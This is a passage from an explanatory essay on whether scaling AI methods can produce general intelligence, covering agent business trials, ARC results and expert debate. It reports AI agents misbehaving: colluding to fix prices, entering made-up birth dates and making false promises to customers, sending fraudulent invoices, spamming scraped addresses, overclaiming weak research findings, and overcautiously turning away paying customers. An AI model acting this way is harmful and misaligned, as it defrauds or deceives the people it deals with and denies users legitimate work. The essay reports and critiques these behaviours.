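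That record should be enough to identify dishonest clients. Suppose that jobs fail 95% of the time for dishonest clients and 20% of the time for honest ones. The probability that a client is dishonest then rises from a third to about 70% after one failure and about 92% after two. But the agent sees only its last 20 turns and its own notes, so it has to write the client's name in its notes to remember it for longer.

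In two-thirds of the runs, the agents' notes listed no client to avoid. Half of the 12 models accepted dishonest clients' jobs more often than they would have by choosing at random. This is a clear failure to adapt, since the agents had seen all the evidence they needed. According to He and colleagues, such clients caused 47% of bankruptcies, and the use of notes predicted success better than anything else. The weakness was not universal, even among these models from early 2026, and Claude Opus 4.6 finished with $1.27 million on average.

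*The Autonomy Illusion*, a blog post from Tech Trenches, describes FoodTruck Bench, a test in which poor judgement of risk is easier to see. Twelve models each ran a simulated food truck for 30 days, starting with $2,000. Eight took out loans and went bankrupt, while the four that never borrowed survived. The post attributes the bankruptcies to the loans, but the models borrowed when they were already losing money, so the debt may have been a symptom of failure as much as a cause. Borrowing to keep a losing business going is still a bad bet, though the post notes that people make the same mistake. The test is also small, with one developer and five runs per model.

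Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* describes another simulation, in which an agent runs a vending machine for a year and deals with suppliers who try to exploit it. According to Futurism's *AIs Controlling Vending Machines Start Cartel After Being Told to Maximize Profits*, GPT-5.1 paid a supplier before it had an order specification, and the supplier had gone out of business. Opus 4.6 turned $500 into just over $8,000 on average. Fable 5, a newer and generally stronger model, later averaged about $5,700, so success in these markets does not depend only on general ability.

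In a version of the test with several competing machines, Opus 4.6 persuaded its rivals to fix prices, which raised the price of bottled water to $3. It also steered them towards expensive suppliers. People in business have long used both tactics, though price-fixing is illegal in most countries. The agent was applying familiar patterns, but it had to recognise that they would work on these particular rivals.

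### Fifteen real businesses

Because a simulator contains only the surprises its programmers put in, Andon Labs, the company behind the vending-machine tests, had three newer models run real businesses in a test called MMM-Bench. *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4 Neon each started five businesses, with $1,000 per business. Every business had a bank account, a debit card, a way to take payments, web hosting and email.

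The agents decided what to sell, but it had to be something a customer could not get just by asking a chatbot. They could not send unsolicited sales messages, and they had to offer easy refunds and deliver within 24 hours. The businesses opened on 30 November 2026 and ran for 77 hours.

All 15 lost money. The table combines Faisal's revenue figures with the result for each business on the test's own page, Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench*:

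| Model | Sales | Revenue | Average loss | Smallest and largest loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0 | $0 | $89 | $18 and $254 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 11 | $698 | $203 | $95 and $503 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 1 | $128 | $256 | $130 and $311 |

Astra came first without selling anything. It spent only $65 per business on adverts, asked for human help 21 times and would not accept websites' terms of service on a business's behalf. It read the 24-hour delivery rule so strictly that it turned away paying customers. A business that never opened would have lost nothing and beaten all 15, so a high rank reflects caution more than skill. Spending little may have been reasonable over three days, but turning away buyers was poor judgement.

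Fable 5.2 made nearly all the sales but paid too much for them. Its worst result came from a business that prints funeral programmes on the day of the order. The business took in $338 from two orders and lost $503, so it must have spent about $841. All of Fable's sales came through Google Ads, and 1.7% of the people who clicked an ad bought something. Faisal gives about 4% as typical for businesses that people run.

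That gap accounts for most of Fable's losses. Its five businesses spent about $1,710 in total. If 4% of clicks had led to similar purchases, they would have made about 26 sales and taken in about $1,640. That is slightly less than they spent, even before the cost of filling the extra orders. A person with typical selling skills and the same adverts would probably have lost money over those three days too, though much less.

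Gemini 4 Neon completed tasks that the other two models passed to a person. It also entered made-up birth dates on sign-up forms twice and promised customers things it did not yet have. The made-up dates and the promises are failures of honesty, and are little evidence of whether the model can adapt.

The test was too short to show much about adaptation. With 11 sales across five businesses, even Fable had almost no evidence of what customers wanted. The run-up to Christmas is also an unusual time to sell, and no people ran businesses under the same rules for comparison. Andon Labs concluded that leading models cannot yet run a profitable business on their own but are getting close. The results support the claim that they cannot yet do it, but judging whether they are getting close would require longer trials.

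### Looser rules and a longer trial

MMM-Bench did not count the cost of running the models, which can exceed everything else an agent spends. Bottleneck Labs' *7 AI models ran real businesses* (2026) describes an experiment in which seven agents each had $300, a computer and 72 hours to make as much money as possible. None earned anything. Together they used about $2,800 worth of computing, or $400 each, and spent only about $360 on real-world transactions.

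Qwen 3.8 sent so many emails that the service providers blocked it. It then sent strangers invoices totaling $12,431 for work it had not done. Grok 4.5 collected about 780 job seekers' addresses from an online forum and sent them spam. Bottleneck Labs voided the invoices and disabled the email accounts.

Qwen adapted in a narrow sense, because it tried another method when one stopped working. The new method was worse, since people rarely give strangers money for nothing in return and may well report them for fraud. Qwen needed better judgement about which changes were worth making. Most of the other agents had a simpler problem. They chose to sleep most of the time. Muse slept for more than 40 hours without a break, over half the time available. Sleeping might be reasonable for an agent that expects to wait weeks for results, but it is a bad plan for one with a three-day deadline and no customers.

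Andon Labs is also running a much longer trial. According to Observer's *Meet Luna, an A.I. Agent Managing a Brick-and-Mortar Store* (2026), it signed a three-year lease on a shop in San Francisco at $7,500 a month and put Luna, an agent based on Claude, in charge. Luna had $100,000, a company credit card and two human employees. The shop sells snacks, candles and books. In September, Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026) cited a report by the news site SFGate of a visit when the shop had no customers and was losing money fast.

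The rent alone is $90,000 a year, and many shops with human managers also lose money in their first months. Researchers cannot tell from a single shop whether the manager, the stock or the location caused the losses. To find out whether agents cope with a real market worse than people do, they would have to give both the same money, premises and time, and repeat the trial in enough places to average out luck.

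## Whether scaling existing methods could produce general intelligence

When agents lose money running a business, their developers usually try to fix the problem with a stronger model. They get one largely by scaling, which means applying existing methods with more computation, more data or larger models. According to premise 5, this only adds to the patterns a model stores, but whether that is true depends on what they scale.

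### Four kinds of scaling

Developers can scale pre-training by running more text through a larger network. They can scale reinforcement learning by having the model attempt more problems. After training, they can use more computation on each answer by having the model write a longer chain of thought or make several attempts. They can also expand the system around the model by adding more agents that work together and more memory of earlier steps.

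More computation per answer cannot add to a model's stored patterns, because the weights stay the same. If the extra computation makes the model better at unfamiliar problems, the model must be making better use of the patterns it already has. Memory does add material, but that material is the model's own work on the current task. GPT-6 Astra scored far higher on ARC-AGI-3 when the harness kept its reasoning, but Business Standard's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra revives AGI debate as autonomy, cyber skills improve* points out that the model itself was the same. Taken literally, then, premise 5 can be true only of scaling in training.

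Developers rarely scale one thing at a time, so it is hard to tell which kind of scaling caused an improvement. Second Thoughts' *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch* estimates that the world's AI computing capacity has grown 1,000-fold since the start of 2022, and companies have used it in all four ways. Pre-training has also improved in ways other than size. Patel (2026), in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, describes a study with Jerry Han, a Princeton student, that compared the public datasets and network designs of 2019 to 2026. The study found that better data explained more of the progress than better designs did, mainly because researchers had learned to filter text and to generate useful synthetic text.

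### Bigger base models

Chollet's best evidence for premise 5 comes from base models, which have not had the later training in reasoning. In 2025 he estimated that they had grown roughly 50,000-fold since 2019. Over that period their scores on ARC-AGI-1 rose from zero to about 10%, while people score above 95%, according to The Decoder's *François Chollet on the end of scaling*.

A 50,000-fold increase is about 4.7 tenfold increases, each of which added about two percentage points. At that rate, reaching 85% would take another 35 tenfold increases, which is physically impossible. This calculation shows why Chollet thought bigger base models were a hopeless way to get this ability, though it is not a sensible forecast, since scores on many benchmarks stay flat for years and then climb quickly.

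One weakness of this evidence is that those models had to answer almost immediately, so their low scores might reflect too little chance to reason as much as too little knowledge. Later results support this explanation. OpenAI's o3 scored 75.7% at the end of 2024 without anything close to another 35 tenfold increases in scale, because it could reason at length before answering. Cognizant's tiny network, trained only on ARC puzzles, later did about as well on the public ones, so ARC-AGI-1 never required a huge model.

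Chollet's figures therefore show that enlarging base models was a very inefficient way to produce this skill. What those models learned may still have been useful for it, because developers build reasoning models on top of pre-trained ones. Afifi-Sabet, in *Quote of the day by ARC Prize co-founder François Chollet*, recalls Chollet's 2024 remark that OpenAI had set back progress towards general intelligence by five to ten years by drawing money and attention into language models. That judgement looks wrong now that descendants of those language models have nearly perfect scores on his tests.

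### Whether reasoning is a new method

Chollet describes a shift in 2024 to test-time adaptation, in which a system modifies its own state while it works on a problem. He includes test-time training, program synthesis and chains of thought in this category, and sees the shift as a break with the era of scaling.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said in Patel's early 2026 interview *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"* that he still held a hypothesis he had written down in 2017, "The Big Blob of Compute". According to this hypothesis, a short list of inputs drives progress. *On Dwarkesh Patel's 2026 Podcast With Dario Amodei* lists these inputs, which include computation, the amount and quality of data, the length of training and an objective that keeps working at larger scales. On this view, reinforcement learning continues the same approach by applying more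 computation to another objective.

Today's AI agents combine older methods. In Burry, Clark and colleagues' *The AI revolution is here. Will the economy survive the transition?*, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark recalls that in 2017 most people expected general systems to come from training agents from scratch on harder and harder tasks. That approach produced superhuman players of particular games but no general systems. Pre-training on large datasets worked much better, and developers are now building agents again, this time from pre-trained models.

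A system built from existing methods can still do something new. A transformer with 100 layers can carry out at most about 100 operations in sequence before it produces a token. If it first writes 10,000 tokens of working, each able to build on the earlier ones, it can carry out up to a million. A base model ten times as large has far more patterns available at each operation, but it can't carry out ten times as many operations in sequence. Letting a model write out its working therefore changes which problems it can solve, as pencil and paper do for a person.

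Whether reasoning counts as a new method is partly a matter of taste, but the choice affects the argument. If reasoning is new, Chollet's claim about base models stands, but the conclusion no longer applies to the systems that companies are now scaling. If reasoning is an existing method, premise 5 is false as stated, since reasoning models have built solutions that were not already stored. A defender of the argument cannot treat reasoning as new to explain o3's success and then as an existing method to predict that o3's successors will fail.

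### Work that a computer cannot check

The more recent kinds of scaling help most when a computer can check the result. Suppose a model solves a certain problem in 2% of its attempts. If it makes 100 independent attempts and a program tests each one, the chance of at least one success is

1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰ ≈ 87%.

Without a way to check its answers, the model has to choose among 100 of them, of which perhaps two are right. If its chance of success on each attempt is zero, more attempts won't help.

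Reinforcement learning also depends on checking, because something has to recognise a success before training can strengthen whatever led to it. This is harder for long tasks. A thousand attempts at a one-minute problem take about 17 hours, while a thousand attempts at a six-day research project take over 16 years of running time and produce a thousand papers that someone has to read. Developers can run the attempts in parallel, but that does not make the papers easier to judge. Outsiders cannot calculate the gains from further reinforcement learning because, as Patel told Amodei, it has no publicly known scaling law like the one for pre-training.

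Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, tested agents on uncheckable work. They took the central questions of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. For each question, an agent running on Claude Opus 4.8 got six days, $3,000 of model use, further credit for experiments and full web access. The researchers who wrote the original papers graded the agent's papers as they would for the conference, giving one 2 out of 6 and the other 1 out of 6, both clear rejections.

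The agents did all the engineering without help, and their initial ideas closely resembled those of the human authors. But they tested these ideas on small datasets they had assembled by hand or generated, got weak negative results and presented them as findings. Both agents gave up their most ambitious aims within ten hours. They also asked other AI systems to review their drafts. In dozens of rounds, these reviewers never recommended acceptance, and they pointed out many of the faults that the human graders later found. The agents responded by adding caveats to their text when they should have changed the research.

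This failure differs from mistaking a new game for Breakout, because the agents had been told that their approach was not working and responded badly. A fire commander, by contrast, changes a plan after foreseeing a problem with it. More computation would probably not have helped the agents, because both stopped with more than half of their model budget unused. GPT-5.6 Sol, using OpenAI's own harness, made nearly all the same mistakes on one of the questions.

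Two papers are a very small sample, and the experiment came before GPT-6 Astra. The graders also knew that an AI had written the papers, and they had their own preferred answers to the questions. Still, they complained about basic flaws, such as conclusions that did not follow from the evidence, and these complaints are hard to attribute to taste.

In November, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, described a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on verifiable tasks and on open-ended ones. The gap is real, but it is less certain that it is growing, because showing that would require repeated measurements of open-ended work, and their own series has only begun. *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* (2026) describes an earlier experiment from the same project that went much better. The task, building a simple iPhone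 app and getting it into Apple's App Store, was long and messy but had a clear finish. The agent completed it with one avoidable intervention by a person, after it lost track of where some credentials were.

A task can be hard for AI agents even when a computer can check the result. According to OpenAI figures reported in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026), the company's agents complete 46% of research tasks of two to four hours without human help, but fail 75% of complex coding tasks on inference, the software that runs a trained model. A computer can test such code, so difficulty in checking results can't be the only thing limiting the agents.

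### The doubters' reasons

Sutton objects that models learn by imitating text instead of from the results of their own actions. Reinforcement learning partly addresses this objection, but that learning stops when training ends, so his argument for continual learning still holds.

Lee argues in *I don’t think we are close to “AI scientists”* that a scientist develops a feel for an experiment over months of work, whereas a model with frozen weights has no reliable way to develop one from what it sees in use. ChatGPT had picked up a feel for Lee's own style in training. When he pasted in part of an unpublished essay of his, it named him as the author after nine paragraphs but could not say how it knew. He thinks the solution may require rethinking the transformer. Notes and long contexts are only a partial remedy, because people can't write down knowledge they can't put into words. Amodei still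 expects in-context learning to meet much of this need, as something between a person's short-term and long-term learning.

Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, argues that text contains too little information about the physical world, and that systems should learn to predict physical events from sources such as video. He has also argued that generating one token at a time is bound to fail for long answers. If each token has a probability e of taking the answer irreparably off course, an answer of n tokens stays on course with probability (1 − e)ⁿ. For an error rate of one in a thousand and an answer of 10,000 tokens, that probability is about one in 22,000. The formula is correct, but it assumes that no mistake can be undone. Reasoning models often correct their mistakes partway through an answer, and the long proofs of 2026 would have been practically impossible if they could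 not. These proofs do much less to weaken LeCun's argument about the physical world, since writing a proof requires no knowledge of how physical objects behave.

Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who had done as much as anyone to make scaling popular, told Patel in November 2025 that models generalise dramatically worse than people. He compared a student who practises competitive programming for 10,000 hours and learns every known technique with one who practises for 100 hours and also does well. Most people would expect the second student to have the better career, and Sutskever said that models are like the first, but to an even greater degree. His comparison is close to Chollet's distinction between skill and intelligence.

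Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist, has long argued that neural networks need symbolic world models, which are explicit records of objects and rules that a system can manipulate. In his *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* (2026), he calls it extraordinarily vindicating that Astra wrote such records while playing ARC-AGI-3. The success could equally count against him, depending on how Astra gained the ability. If ordinary training led a language model to keep symbolic notes, scaling supplied what he said was missing, but if OpenAI added a separate component to keep them, he was right that scaling was not enough. Marcus himself complains that outsiders know little about how the system works. He says the key question is how robust the ability is, and he expects plenty of trouble with open-ended tasks in the real world.

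### Why others expect scaling to work

One reason to expect more from scaling is that a system cannot predict varied data well without learning how the data came about. In a well-known example from 2023, Sutskever described a detective novel in which the detective names the murderer near the end. If the novel is new, a model cannot predict the name from a stored phrase and has to follow the clues. Training that rewards good prediction therefore also rewards whatever procedure works out the answer.

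The small network that learned addition modulo 113 did learn a general procedure, since it could compute sums it had never seen. But good prediction does not always require one. The weather networks trained without strong storms had good average scores but could not forecast a Category 5 cyclone. A model may likewise identify the murderer in a novel fairly often by picking the least suspicious character, a pattern from other novels. Training favours the general procedure only if shortcuts fail often enough to noticeably increase the training error.

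Another reason, which Patel gave in 2024, is that broad training may leave little that is unfamiliar. This argument is stronger if models store parts that they can recombine. Patel notes that developers first worked out reasoning models on school mathematics and simple programming, and that people now find them useful in many other fields. Amodei told Patel that models generalise a good deal beyond the tasks that a computer can check. *On Dwarkesh Patel's 2026 Podcast With Dario Amodei* mostly agrees, but adds that models do less well on those other tasks than on the kinds they trained on.

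That qualification matters because general intelligence includes learning efficiently. A system that has practised nearly everything may be able to do nearly everything and still learn slowly when it meets an exception. Its supporters would then have to show that exceptions are rare or have minor consequences, as is mostly the case for Waymo's cars.

### How forecasts moved in 2026

When ARC-AGI-3 came out and the best models scored below 1%, Chollet said that any rapid improvement would represent real progress towards general intelligence, according to Semafor's *AI research foundation releases test that will warn when AGI arrives*. The improvement took about six months. Pixel Magazine's *GPT-6 Astra baralha benchmarks, mas acelera previsão de AGI* (2026) reported in September that he called progress twice as fast as he had predicted and brought forward his forecast of general intelligence.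 He deserves credit for keeping to the standard he had set, since many people who design a test find new reasons to dismiss it once a machine passes. The same article notes that other measures moved less, and that GPT-6 Astra scored 61 points on one independent index, the same as GPT-5.6 Sol.

In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, Patel (2026) expects AI to match the best human experts in every field by 2030. Earlier in the year, he would have said that superintelligence, meaning AI well beyond human ability, was at least most of a decade away. A major reason for the change was the speed of progress in mathematics, from models that could not reliably add four-digit numbers in 2023 to the solution of a famous problem about the flow of fluids in 2026.

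Yet Patel did not conclude that present systems are general. Eleven days later, he described GPT-6 as a narrow intelligence that can solve a Millennium Prize problem but cannot do the job of his video editor, and said AI was still worse than people at almost everything. His new forecast depends on AI improving AI.

Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, thinks full automation is as likely to come before 2040 as after. In Patel's *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026), he gave about a 20% chance that an explosion in AI research would lead AI to surpass every human expert before 2029. Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, put the chance above 50%. Erdil still expects that by next year models will be able to beat any video game on Steam and control robots that fold laundry at roughly human speed.

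### Letting AI find the missing method

Kokotajlo accepts that present systems need far more data than people do, but he expects this and similar limitations to "melt away" once AI has taken over AI research. If he is right, scaling existing methods could lead to general intelligence even if it cannot produce it directly, because those methods would produce an AI researcher that then develops a method that works.

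Some features of AI research favour this possibility. Patel argues that mathematicians mostly value proofs for the understanding they bring, while AI companies are happy with any trick that makes training more efficient, even if nobody knows why it works. Toby Ord has objected that there is very little evidence that AI can ask powerful questions or open up new fields. Patel replies that models solved one of the most famous problems in mathematics without that ability. He adds that progress in AI has needed little new theory. For example, he cites AI researcher Sholto Douglas's view that people could have invented the transformer two years earlier, because others had already identified its main component, attention, as useful. However, such cases are easier to spot in hindsight, and nobody knows whether the components of the next method have also been identified already.

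AI is already speeding up AI development. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, spent eleven weeks examining Anthropic's internal data. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that, on an index of benchmark scores, the company's models have improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Faster growth in training computation did not cause this. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) adds that METR attributes about 80% of the acceleration to the use of AI, with a lot of uncertainty, and warns that the index covers tasks that are easy to check and so may overstate the gain. Readers also have to take much of this on trust because, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic removed most of the evidence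 METR had found most informative.

So far, people still direct the research, which limits how much AI can speed it up. In ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish summarises METR as finding that AI cannot yet make the most important contributions to training on its own. Anthropic's staff estimated in informal polls that the latest model made them about 12 times as productive, though METR considered this very weak evidence. Suppose half of the work in developing a model really does go 12 times as fast and the other half goes no faster. A project that took 100 days would then take about 54 (50 + 50/12), so development would be only 1.85 times as fast overall. Even if the first half took no time, the overall pace would only double. Going much faster would require AI to take over the other half, which may well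 include the kind of judgement that was missing in the test by Kirgis and colleagues.

If AI can do AI research, whether progress explodes depends on how quickly the problems get harder. Suppose the first round of improvements takes 12 months, and each round doubles the speed of research. If every round requires the same amount of work, the rounds take 12, 6, 3 and 1.5 months, and any number of them fits into two years. If each round requires twice as much work as the one before, every round takes 12 months. If it requires three times as much, the rounds take 12, 18 and 27 months, and progress slows down. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, calculates that if the present acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. Erdil does not think the evidence justifies much confidence that such a loop could continue for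 many rounds with a fixed supply of chips and data.

Patel also quotes Cindy Wu's objection about what an automated researcher would aim for. Wu argues that most of the work of building general intelligence is turning a vague goal into a measure that a system can't cheat. Patel answers that good measures exist, such as how well a model predicts text it has not seen and how fast it masters an unfamiliar video game.

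Chollet's figures give reason to doubt the first of these. Bigger base models predicted text steadily better over the 50,000-fold scale-up, while their ARC scores hardly moved. The second measure has a similar problem, though it sounds much closer to general intelligence. Astra now learns new games in fewer moves than most people, yet Patel still can't use it as a video editor. An automated researcher could therefore do very well on either measure without achieving what Patel wants. The indirect route could still work, because a researcher can use many measures at once and a real breakthrough should show up on most of them. But the gap between checkable and open-ended work also exists within AI research, and Patel's argument depends on that gap being small there.

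### Automation without general intelligence

OpenAI's charter defines artificial general intelligence as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". A system that had practised most kinds of paid work could meet that definition even if it learned new kinds slowly. In 2024, Patel described to Chollet a model of this sort, trained on recordings of every remote worker. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reports that Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, said at Astra's launch that people may one day date the arrival of general intelligence to this model. That was premature by the charter's standard, because Astra scored 41.4% on AutomationBench, a test of automating work that takes several steps.

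AI may automate much work even if no system can do all of it. Amodei thinks AI could automate software engineering even if it generalised poorly beyond tasks whose results can be checked, because a computer can check most of what an engineer produces, though not whether the whole company is doing well. Many open-ended jobs also include tasks whose results can be checked. An agent that cannot judge whether a research question is worth asking can still run the experiments, as the agents in the NeurIPS test did.

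Narayanan expects AI to have effects as large as electricity's, but over decades. In Mounk's interview *Arvind Narayanan on Why AI Isn't All That Revolutionary*, he argues that many obstacles stand between a capable model and a changed economy. For example, Kapoor and colleagues say that AI may well speed up drug discovery, but patients would still wait years for clinical trials. A more general model would not by itself shorten the trials, so a lack of general intelligence may not be what delays the benefits.

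None of this counts against the conclusion itself, which is about general intelligence rather than usefulness, but it does count against people who take the conclusion to mean that AI will have little effect.

### What each position can still defend

After the results of 2026, hardly anyone can defend the conclusion in its original form, but most of the doubters can defend something narrower, and even Patel keeps part of it:

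| Position | Claim it can still defend |
|---|---|
| Chollet | Enlarging base models alone would not have been enough. |
| Sutton and Lee | A system whose weights stop changing will not learn some skills as people do, however large it is. |
| LeCun | Scaling on text and code will not give a system a person's grasp of the physical world. |
| Sutskever | Models need far more practice than people do, and more practice does not cure this. |
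| Marcus | Reliable reasoning needs explicit symbols, wherever they come from. |
| Kapoor and colleagues | Success on checkable tasks is a poor guide to success on open-ended ones. |
| Erdil | Existing methods will probably not lead to full automation within a few years. |
| Patel | Existing methods will not be general themselves, but may soon build something that is. |
| Amodei | None. He needs premise 5 to be false for all the kinds of scaling taken together. |

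Chollet's claim has the most direct evidence, but it matters least now because no leading company relies on base models alone. A company could test Sutton's and Lee's claims by giving two copies of the same model the same months of work. One copy would have fixed weights and good notes, while the other's weights would keep changing. If the copy with notes did as well, fixed weights would be a smaller handicap than either Sutton or Lee thinks.
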